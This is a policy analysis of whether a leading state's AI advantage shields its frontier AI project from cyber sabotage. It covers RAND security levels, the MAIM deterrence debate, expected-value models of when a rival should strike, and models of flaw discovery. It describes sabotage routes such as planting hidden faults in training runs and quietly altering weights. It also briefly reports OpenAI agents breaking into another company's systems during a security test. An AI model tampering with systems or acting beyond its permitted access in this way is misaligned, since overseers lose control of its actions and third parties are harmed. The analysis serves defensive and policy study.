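# Does an AI lead protect a state's AI project from cyber sabotage?

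## What sabotage of an AI project is, and what the offense-defense balance measures

A frontier AI project consists of the people, code, computing clusters, suppliers and model weights that a state or company uses to build its most capable AI. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Because advanced AI could upset the balance of power between countries, Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments might take "substantial actions" to interfere with one another's projects. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier development.

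Sabotage of an AI project is deliberate action to delay, damage or discredit it. The leading state is the one with the most capable AI, and the likely saboteur is a trailing state, a rival with less capable AI. The leader could be the United States, China or another country. It may soon have a near-AGI system, an AI close to matching skilled people across most intellectual work, including software security and AI research. Such a system could search the project's software for weaknesses and monitor its networks constantly. This might make sabotage harder just when a rival most wants to attempt it, although the rival has AI too.

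### The parts of a project, and how sabotage differs from theft

A saboteur can disrupt any of these:

- Code: the software that prepares data, runs the training and measures the results. A planted error can spoil weeks of work before anyone sees that the results are wrong.
- Training runs: a run ties up many thousands of advanced chips. An interruption loses the work done since the last saved copy, and a run that has gone subtly wrong may have to start again.
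- Clusters: the chips themselves, with their power, cooling and networks.
- Staff: few people know how to make a very large run work. Losing them, or having to suspect them, slows everyone else.
- Suppliers: cloud companies, equipment makers, data vendors and the authors of dependencies (software written by others that the project's own software needs in order to run). The project cannot repair most of these by itself.
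- Model weights: deletion does little harm if good backups exist. Quiet alteration could do more, because staff would go on trusting a damaged model.

Stealing a model's weights helps a rival catch up but leaves the leader with everything it had, whereas sabotage sets the leader back, though the saboteur may take nothing. Defenses against the two overlap only in part. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and RAND (2024), an American research organization, considers that size a help to the defender because so large a copy is easier to notice or block. A cap on how fast data can leave a cluster therefore hinders a thief, but it does nothing against an intruder who only wants to damage what is inside.

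Developers have begun to treat sabotage and theft separately. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, keeps an archive of its past security targets called *Previous goals*. It includes the worry that very sophisticated attackers might break in and modify trained models, to sabotage the company's work or to use the models for their own ends. Anthropic responded with a check that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. By October 19, 2026, it had a prototype running on live systems, and related signing of its internal traffic had caught one harmless glitch. The check guards against substituted weights but would not stop anyone from copying the model.

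### Why the measure is delay, and what a failed attempt costs

The damage from sabotage is better measured in months of delay, relative to the size of the leader's lead, than in money. If a leader loses an expensive cluster but moves the work to spare machines within a week, its rival has gained only a week. A small corruption that forces the leader to repeat a three-month training run gives the rival three months at very little expense. A two-month delay matters a great deal to a state that is three months ahead and much less to one that is two years ahead.

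Each lost month also sets the leader back further as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling of the rate of progress. At that pace, a leader who loses a month loses two months of progress at the old rate. Sabotage therefore becomes more valuable to the rival just as the leader's AI may be making it harder.

A developer that no longer trusts its own environment can lose weeks checking and rebuilding it, even if nobody has destroyed anything. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems during a security test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its training infrastructure, and held back its larger runs for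 longer, restarting a big one on August 28. No rival caused this delay, and discovering an intrusion by a foreign state would presumably cause one at least as long. Barnett and Scher go further and suggest that the threat of sabotage alone could be enough to keep AI progress slow.

Failed attempts have consequences that limit how often a rival can try. RAND points out that a flaw in widely used software can serve many operations, and that each use risks exposing it. A leader that detects an attempt also learns which route to close and may retaliate. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten of them give about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A rival that can fail nine times without consequence therefore has a good chance even against strong defenses, while one that expects to be caught and punished after its first failure has only a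 10% chance.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and intrusions

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker can use, and a patch is the repair. The patch gap is the time between a flaw becoming known and its patch being installed. It includes the time the software's maker takes to write the patch and the time each user takes to install it. Attackers also use zero-days, which are flaws the maker has not yet discovered and so has had no days to fix. The patch gap for these flaws starts only once they become known.

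Old software flaws do a surprising amount of damage. One of RAND's examples is the breach of LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords. It began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, which the software's maker had patched more than two years earlier. RAND also counted almost 30,000 vulnerabilities of the most severe class reported over roughly a decade, while one crowdsourced database listed at least 186 vulnerabilities from 2022 as used in real attacks. Defenders have to fix far more flaws than attackers use, without knowing which ones those will be.

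An intrusion is unauthorized entry into a network. Attackers rarely enter at the system they are targeting. They get in somewhere weak, widen their access, and work toward the target, and each step gives the defender a chance to notice them. Anomaly detection means looking for activity that departs from a system's normal behavior. Hardening means removing flaws, limiting access and isolating systems so that an attack is less likely to succeed. Skilled intruders are still hard to detect. RAND writes that most operations by advanced groups, which include state actors, last for years before anyone discovers them.

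AI can help attackers or defenders by finding unknown flaws, shortening the patch gap, spotting intruders, or helping intruders hide. Finding a flaw helps the defender only if the flaw is repaired before an attacker finds and uses it.

### What the offense-defense balance measures

In its simplest form, the offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the idea in 1978 to explain when states are likely to fight. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending, each side has a reason to strike first. An old rule of thumb for land war is that an invader needs three times the defender's strength. Many writers believe that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, but there is no consensus.

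Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found that scholars use "offense-defense balance" for different outcomes: the likelihood of conflict, money spent, damage done, the power to coerce, and difficulty or inconvenience. He doubts that defining a single balance is feasible or even desirable. Even the cost measure is unreliable, since published estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by six orders of magnitude.

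The answer can depend on the measure used, as a hypothetical case shows. A trailing state spends $10 million on each attempt to sabotage the leader's project. Half the attempts succeed, and each success delays the leader by one month. The leader then spends $300 million on hardening and moves its work into one well-guarded cluster. An attempt now costs $20 million and only one in five succeeds, but each success stops the whole project for six months.

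| Measure | Before | After | Side that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $10 million | $20 million | Defense |
| Probability of success | 50% | 20% | Defense |
| Delay from one success | 1 month | 6 months | Offense |
| Expected delay per attempt | 0.5 months | 1.2 months | Offense |
| Attacker's cost per expected month of delay | $20 million | about $17 million | Offense |

For a rival trying to gain time, the last row is what matters, together with the consequences of being detected. A security team that reported only the probability of success would see a major improvement in security. Evidence that AI makes break-ins rarer is therefore only part of an answer.

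Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of the attacker's advantages and weaken others, and he gives no overall verdict. He collected arguments from the literature and reasoned about each, and he calls his assessments preliminary. They cover every kind of target, from schools to ministries. A frontier AI project is an unusual target because it has a lot of money, skilled staff and first access to its own models.

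### RAND's security levels, and where developers stand

Most developers and critics now use the scale in RAND's report to discuss the security of AI projects. RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted 38 ways to steal model weights into nine categories, and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. The scale ranks attackers by capacity, not nationality, so it applies equally to Chinese and American projects.

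| Level | Attackers it should likely stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations of the leading state-backed groups, of a kind those states can run over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

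RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, the weights are kept mostly on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that developers would need help from the national security community. Its experts agreed closely on the two lowest levels but hardly at all on the top two. Some believed that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

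RAND wrote the security levels to prevent theft and explicitly excluded protecting a model's integrity and availability, which are what a saboteur attacks. Many of the measures still help against sabotage, because limiting access, monitoring closely and isolating systems hinder any intruder. One SL5 rule may help a saboteur, though, because it puts security ahead of availability. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, so a project that is very hard to steal from could be slower to recover when something breaks.

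Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI assigns itself a security level in its main 2026 security statements. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but adds that the company cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Anthropic's scaling policy of July 2026 recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research, but the company declines to commit to that level unilaterally. When it announced an earlier version of the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's assessment of SL5 as a sign of how hard the strongest protections would be for one company. Anthropic thinks such automation is plausible as soon as early 2027, months before the July 1, 2027 target date for its main hardening effort.

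OpenAI describes its security measures without rating them on a scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of the weights and more monitoring for Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. AI Lab Watch, a site critical of developers' security plans, reports that Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4 as models grow more capable, with SL4 recommended once AI research proceeds with almost no human involvement. These recommendations do not show what DeepMind has built.

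*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article from Attack Surface AI, gives the only overall estimate. It puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, which means they are protected against criminals and insiders but not against states. This is an outsider's judgment, made without access to the companies' defenses, but it is consistent with the companies' own wording, and none of them claims to be able to stop a determined state.

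### AI in late 2026, and two rival hypotheses

By late 2026 AI was doing much of the routine work of building AI, though developers did not claim that it had replaced their researchers. *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that scores on a standard software-engineering benchmark rose from about 60% at the start of 2025 to around 80% a year later, and that Anthropic's Mythos scored 93%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated that benchmark flawed in September 2026, so the last few points deserve little weight. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), an account of the Risk Report that Anthropic published on August 14, says that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products, and that research was significantly faster but not yet, in the company's view, twice as fast. rud.is'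 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, which makes further progress harder to measure. OpenAI said on September 1 that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown software flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers themselves.

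Two hypotheses about sabotage fit these facts. The first is that an AI lead protects the leading project, because it has the best model before anyone else and can use it to find and patch flaws in its own code and monitor its networks. A rival with weaker AI would then face a target that gets harder to sabotage every month. OpenAI expressed this hope in August 2026, when it wrote that such models "should help defenders identify and address vulnerabilities before attackers do." If the hypothesis is right, a rival must act early or lose the chance to sabotage the project. That would also weaken Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

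The second hypothesis is that AI helps the trailing attacker more. The attacker needs only one way in, perhaps through a supplier or an old computer that the leader's AI never examined, and a model somewhat behind the best may be good enough to find it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives this some support. It found that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals, and in every case it described, from December 2025 to August 2026, the attackers had used models below Anthropic's most capable tier. But Anthropic saw these attacks because they ran on its own products, and they are weak evidence of how the same attackers would fare against a hardened AI project. A state that already has skilled hackers also gains less from the labor AI saves than a lone criminal does. The trailing state would have the advantage only if its AI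 could find the remaining ways in faster than the leader could close them, and the leader has a better model and access to its own source code.

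## The deterrence argument: does the chance to sabotage a rival's project close?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed MAIM, the best-known plan for using sabotage as a deliberate policy. The threat of sabotage is meant to discourage every state from an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

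This can work only while AI projects stay fairly easy to sabotage, which an AI lead may change.

### MAIM and its ladder

The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is well beyond near-AGI. A state that alone had superintelligence and kept control of it might develop weapons that no rival could resist, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Because either outcome threatens the survival of other states, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect those states to disable a threatening project rather than wait.

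The possible responses escalate from espionage, to learn how far a project has come, to covert sabotage that degrades training runs, then overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers, and finally broader hostilities that could reach targets with no connection to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for proceeding in steps because this gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough.

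Barnett and Scher describe a similar ladder and think such a regime may be the default, so states could end up in it without any agreement. They think it is probably safer than an international arms race, but warn that a state could still build a dangerous AI under it.

The clearest trigger for sabotage is what MAIM's supporters call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and build their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that developers do now. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give a rival time to notice and respond.

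MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because each could still destroy the other after being struck. Under MAIM, the rival instead acts first, by sabotaging the AI project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the sabotage.

The deterrence argument depends on a rival's AI project staying vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings between states not to fortify their AI projects. They model this on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed exposed to the other's missiles.

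### The closing-window argument, step by step

The closing-window argument holds that a rival must attempt cyber sabotage early or lose the option. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The target's AI improves the project's defenses against sabotage through its software and networks.
2. The project puts the improvement to use in time, before a rival acts.
3. Nothing offsets the improvement on the attacking side, such as better AI in the rival's hands.
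4. Therefore, cyber sabotage works early or not at all.

None of the main essays for and against MAIM sets out all of these steps. Hendrycks and colleagues write of rivals who may act "before their window closes", but Mazarr, a critic, gives the fullest explanation of why it would close. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that a side that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it will be able to prevent the other side from attacking at all, which would give it a veto over the other's MAIM strategy.

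Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, makes this point in a single sentence as a reason to doubt that MAIM would deter anyone. His claim covers every kind of attack and assumes superintelligence. The closing-window argument applies earlier and only to cyber sabotage, so the leader's AI doesn't need to be as capable. Under this argument, the rival could still consider a physical attack.

The claim that better AI means better defenses has the most support. OpenAI has said it hopes for this. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy include the claim in their summary of MAIM's reasoning in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, where the first state to reach superintelligence would probably improve both its cyber defense and offense. They doubt that MAIM would work, so the claim is common ground between its supporters and critics.

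There is less reason to expect developers to deploy better defenses in time. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax". Participants in a Federation of American Scientists (2026) workshop on AI and cyber risk worried that security practices at frontier companies have not kept up with the strategic value of their models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) forecasts that cyber defense will need years to catch up with AI threats. That forecast covers whole countries, with many owners and a lot of old equipment, and a frontier AI project could plausibly move much faster.

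The least secure premise is that nothing offsets the improvement. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that most assessments expect China to develop models with similar cyber skills in slightly less than a year, if it does not have them already. On that estimate, an American leader would have at most about a year before its rival had a comparable tool. It is also uncertain what the rival could do with such a tool. According to Lohn, defenders benefit because an attacker must get through all of the defenses, which takes time, but the attacker benefits from choosing its target and its moment.

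Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the chance of success falls, so "not at all" is too strong. Karl Mueller, another RAND political scientist, explains why a small chance may still matter in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). When attempts take very few resources, as some attacks on AI targets would, a rival has little reason to stop trying even if the chance of success is minuscule.

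### Does a closing window make an early strike rational?

A falling chance of success is also not enough to make a rival strike early, because a delay may be worth more later. Suppose a rival can make only one attempt. An attempt today would have a 0.6 probability of delaying the leader by 6 months, for an expected delay of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months.

If the rival waits a year, better defenses will have cut the probability of success to 0.2. Success would still delay the leader by 6 months, but each month will by then be worth four times as much, because AI will have sped up the leader's research. The expected value of the later attempt is 0.2 × 6 × 4 = 4.8 of today's months. The rival does better to wait, even though its chance of success falls by two-thirds.

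An early strike is better only if the later probability falls below 0.15, since 0.15 × 6 × 4 = 3.6. In general, the early strike is better when the probability of success falls by a larger factor than the value of a month rises. The break-even point is therefore sensitive to how fast AI research accelerates:

| Value of a month's delay next year, compared with now | Value of waiting, if the later probability is 0.2 | Strike early if the later probability is below |
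|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.2 months | 0.60 |
| 2 times | 2.4 months | 0.30 |
| 3 times | 3.6 months | 0.20 |
| 4 times | 4.8 months | 0.15 |
| 6 times | 7.2 months | 0.10 |

A rival that expects its chance of successful sabotage to fall to 0.2 should strike now if AI doubles the pace of research, but wait if AI quadruples it. To choose, a government would need a forecast of AI research as much as a forecast of cyber defense, and the fourfold speedup is only an assumption.

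The example also assumes a single attempt. If the rival can try now and again next year, and the early attempt does not affect the later one, the two attempts are worth 8.4 months. Even if the early attempt alerts the leader and halves the later probability to 0.1, the total is 3.6 + 2.4 = 6 months, still more than the 4.8 months from waiting. Setting retaliation aside, waiting is better only if an early attempt would push the later probability below 0.05. So whether the rival should wait depends mostly on what it loses when the leader detects it.

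Another advantage of waiting is that the rival may learn whether the leader's project is a real threat. Suppose that exposure and retaliation harm the rival by the equivalent of 2 months per attempt, and that there is an even chance the project turns out to be harmless, so that delaying it is worth nothing. Striking now then has an expected value of 0.5 × 3.6 − 2 = −0.2 months. Waiting, and attacking only if the threat proves real, has an expected value of 0.5 × (4.8 − 2) = 1.4 months. Waiting has this advantage only if the rival can recognize the threat in time.

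A government that fears conquest may not average outcomes in this way. It might prefer a 60% chance of success now to a 20% chance later, however much a month of delay is worth. But early success would only postpone the danger by six months, and the leader would then resume work with better security and more suspicion.

### The critics and the replies

MIRI's main objection to MAIM is that sabotage delays an AI project without stopping it. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its effort will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the consequences of success will outweigh the benefits. MAIM is meant to work by denial, since a state racing for dominance is supposed to expect rivals to disable its project before it is finished.

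Abecassis doubts that sabotage can halt a rival's AI project. Developers track training closely and can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Because AI hardware varies and has many operators, the operators could probably contain an attack before it spread everywhere. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it.

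He concludes that a state with everything to gain would accept the delay. Its rivals would then have to threaten punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and this would be much more likely to end in war.

Developers can restore an earlier copy only if they know something is wrong, which weakens this objection. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a rival might plant hidden faults in a training run, or merely claim to have done so, and that the leader might then not trust its own model for military work. A false claim needs no successful intrusion, but it would have to be believable, and a leader with good checks on its own code and weights would have less reason to worry.

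Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to halt its AI program, because halting means losing the program for certain, while carrying on means losing it only if the sabotage works. Mazarr, restating their objections later, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also expects that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

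Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Rivals can tie the threat of sabotage to especially dangerous activities, such as an intelligence recursion, which gives a state a reason to choose safer methods. This is a good reply to the point about incentives, because a state that gives up one activity keeps the rest of its program. It also makes MAIM a less ambitious proposal, which would slow and steer a race but not prevent anyone from winning. They say the risk of war through misreading comes from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM.

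Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD on seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as clear red lines and a retaliatory strike that is very likely to succeed. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these features and that the other three are in doubt. Their doubts about sabotage include that nobody has tested it on a frontier project and that developers could rebuild or move the work elsewhere.

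Escalation is the other worry. By their account, the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, although it works by disrupting a project in advance. That answers the objections about attribution and surviving a first strike, but not the doubts about whether sabotage would succeed or lead to escalation. A defender of MAIM who commented below Wildeford and Delaney's essay conceded that uncertain success makes MAIM less stable than MAD. The commenter thought this did not matter yet, given "terrible security and few frontier datacenters", but eventually would. On that view, the conditions MAIM depends on are temporary, much as the closing-window argument implies.

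Delaney has tried to quantify the dispute. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the rival, though he says the same logic applies to any pair of states. Russia might have a stronger motive for sabotage than China, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
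| If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

The last row is the product of the others (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25). Delaney describes the claims as largely independent, but the multiplication is valid even if they aren't, because each estimate is conditional on the earlier claims being true.

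The overall figure is the chance that MAIM slows the race as its proponents expect. For a leader worried about sabotage, the chance that the first two claims both hold is more relevant, and it comes to 42%. This is the implied chance that China, fearing disempowerment, does enough damage to delay the United States by six months, whether or not Washington then gives way. It is higher than one might guess from the skeptical tone of much of the criticism.

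The 60% estimate for China's attacks covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes on infrastructure, so blocking cyberattacks would lower it, but not to zero. If better defenses halved it to 30%, the chance of a six-month delay would fall to 21%, and the chance that all three claims hold would fall to about 13%. Delaney presents the estimates as personal judgments, not measurements.

### Should a leading state harden its project?

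Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a leader could not simply protect itself, because protection is slow and expensive. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to move underground easily. Powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They argue that defending against all of this soon would take so much effort that the leader would lose ground in the race.

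They also argue that if a state protects its project while refusing transparency and negotiation, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider stronger measures.

The argument that hardening slows the leader's research is strongest today and may weaken. Much of the work of hardening software is skilled labor, and a near-AGI system could do a large part of it, though it would help much less with power lines, buildings and chip factories. The slowdown would also help the rival even if no attack took place. If hardening slowed the leader's research by 10% for a year, the rival would gain 1.2 months, a third of what the early strike in the example was worth.

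Delaney sets out the policy choice as two lists, depending on which outcome a government prefers:

- Those who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might build data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. They might also forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and can disrupt it without resorting to missiles.
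- Those who prefer the race might harden data centers in advance, invest in training that is spread over many sites, and commit to severe retaliation. They would also try to convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it.

Forgoing the highest security level would have a larger downside than the first list suggests. Delaney's "level 5" matches SL5 on RAND's scale, so a project that stopped short of it would be vulnerable to a top-priority attempt by a major state to copy its weights. Some supporters of MAIM might accept this. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay said weight theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between rivals. A project would actually have this choice if AI made SL5 affordable.

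Making American AI vulnerable enough to reassure China would also be difficult, both physically and politically, because private firms own most of it and it has many redundant parts, as Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks a state cannot have maximum protection and reassuring vulnerability at once. Protection has its own drawback, since the leader pays for most of it in advance and an attacker can target whatever remains exposed.

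Mueller also observes that most measures to protect an AI project add little offensive power, which should make them less alarming than new weapons. This is true of the measures themselves, but a rival may care more about the project they protect. If it believes the project will produce overwhelming weapons, a well-defended project looks like a step toward dominance. The ABM Treaty rested on similar reasoning, since missile defenses could have allowed one side to launch a first strike without fearing retaliation.

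Other RAND authors favor resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and recover. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure and keep spare capacity. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many steps, so no single moment should make a rival desperate. If he is right, the chance for sabotage would probably close gradually too.

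Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (RAND, April 2026) takes a similar approach. It aims to deter conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and by developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI development takes, not to win the race or slow it down.

Hardening lowers the probability that sabotage succeeds, while resilience shortens the delay when it does. In the example above, if the leader could recover in 2 months instead of 6, an early attempt would be worth 1.2 months and a later one 1.6. Both are much less attractive than before, and the rival has no new reason to hurry. This seems better for the leader than a project that is very hard to break into but takes half a year to repair after a successful attack.

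### Could announced hardening provoke an early attack?

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumors of hardening could cause fear. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how such fear might lead to an attack. A state with ambiguous evidence that its rival is close to a breakthrough must either wait for better information and risk losing everything if the threat is real, or strike and risk starting a conflict over an imaginary threat. Each side also knows that the other faces this choice, which adds to the pressure to move first.

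The numerical example shows how announcing better defenses could prompt a rival to attack sooner. A rival that expects a 0.2 chance of success next year waits, because waiting is worth 4.8 months and striking now is worth 3.6. Suppose the leader then announces a hardening program that should cut next year's chance to 0.1. Waiting is now worth only 2.4 months, so the rival should strike at once, before the program is finished.

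The danger of sabotage is greatest when the leading state announces hardening well in advance and completes it late. A serious intrusion takes a long time to set up, so a program that finished within weeks would give the rival little time to prepare. Hardening in secret would avoid setting a deadline, but the rival could still hear rumors of it, and secret defenses do not deter anyone. Steady improvement without a single completion date seems safer than one large, announced upgrade, because the rival never sees a clear last chance to attack.

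Developers are already publishing such plans, including Anthropic's July 2027 target for its main hardening effort. These look like ordinary measures against theft, and a government would probably see them differently from a state program to fortify a secret national project. Neither Hendrycks and Khoja nor Arnold cites a case of a state attacking an AI project because its owner was protecting it. The risk of provoking such an attack is a reasonable inference from deterrence theory, but nobody has measured it.

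Some precautions make hardening less provocative with little downside. Mueller considers it desirable under any strategy to be able to identify attackers, since this discourages covert sabotage without threatening a rival that does not attempt any. He also advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, because a rival acts on what it believes about the technology. He admits that the American government has little control over this, since AI companies have strong incentives to make large claims to attract investment.

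## Models of attack and defense when both sides have AI

The closing-window argument assumes that when both sides get better AI, the defender gains more. Simple mathematical models are a good way to check this assumption because building one requires writing down the conditions under which the assumption holds. None of the models below is specific to AI projects, so the exact numbers matter less than the direction in which they move.

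### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. A common earlier definition treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so if $3 million of attack overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million must overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe let the ratio change with the amount invested.

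"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" by Garfinkel and Dafoe concludes that as attackers and defenders both invest more in finding software flaws, the attacker benefits at first, and the defender benefits once investment is high. The paper calls this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. One of its analogies is a border wall. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is worth much more than twice as much.

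Their formula for software is short. If a system has N flaws, the defender finds D of them and the attacker finds A, the attacker can expect to hold A × (N − D) / N flaws that the defender has missed. The fraction is the chance that any one of the attacker's finds is new to the defender. The formula rests on three stated assumptions:

- The two sides' discoveries are unrelated, so finding a flaw does not make the other side more likely to find it.
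- No new flaws appear during the period.
- Discoveries rise in proportion to effort until none are left.

The formula also assumes immediate repair, so a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it. It covers a single round and counts flaws rather than damage. It leaves out attacks that work by deceiving staff. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions, such as allowing for related discoveries and diminishing returns.

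The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense can do this, because a ship cannot fill the sky with interceptors. More missiles on both sides would therefore keep favoring the attacker. An AI project resembles the border case more than the missile defense case only if its software is limited enough to search thoroughly and changes slowly enough for the search to keep up.

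Some experts expect the same order over time. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, predicts that AI will favor attackers at first and that investment could later shift the advantage to defenders. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* takes a similar view and emphasizes better detection. In the formula, however, the advantage shifts to defenders only when investment is high, so a defender that waits without investing never gains it.

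### A worked illustration

Suppose a project's software contains 1,000 usable flaws. The defender finds and repairs each one with probability d, and the attacker independently finds each one with probability a. On average, the attacker then holds 1,000 × a × (1 − d) flaws that still work.

| Situation | Defender (d) | Attacker (a) | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, weak tools | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90 |
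| Equal, middling tools | 0.5 | 0.5 | 250 |
| Equal, strong tools | 0.95 | 0.95 | about 48 |
| Leader ahead, tools well deployed | 0.95 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Leader ahead, tools poorly deployed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 400 |

When the two sides are equally capable, the attacker does best if each finds half the flaws. If a leader's AI could find 95% of the flaws but finds only half because the leader applies it unevenly, the leader leaves its rival ten times as many flaws (50% instead of 5%).

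The leader's coverage matters more than its lead over the rival. Holding the rival's coverage to 0.8 instead of 0.95 removes only about 8 usable flaws, while raising the leader's coverage from 0.95 to 0.99 removes 32. A project with high coverage could therefore be well protected against a rival with equal AI, while a project with low coverage could be badly protected against a rival with much weaker AI.

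Repair matters as much as discovery. If the leader finds 95% of the flaws but repairs only 60% of those, d falls to 0.57 and the attacker can use 344 flaws. Slow repair is also a problem in practice. In E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*, the acting head of information security for the US government describes a record backlog of unrepaired flaws.

New code also weakens the result, and a project that uses AI to write most of its software produces a lot of new code. Suppose it adds 200 flaws a month. If the code goes into use before the leader's AI has examined it, a rival that finds 80% of flaws could find 160 of them. If the leader's AI examines the code first and catches 95% of the flaws, 10 remain, and the rival can use only 8. Examining the code before use therefore reduces the rival's usable flaws by a factor of twenty, and the main drawback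 is delay.

### When both sides find the same flaws

Two AI systems trained on similar material may well notice the same mistakes. Lohn illustrates why this matters with a strong defensive AI that blocks a million likely methods of attack and a weaker attacking AI that tries a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker may try a method the defender hasn't blocked, but if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds, all thousand are blocked.

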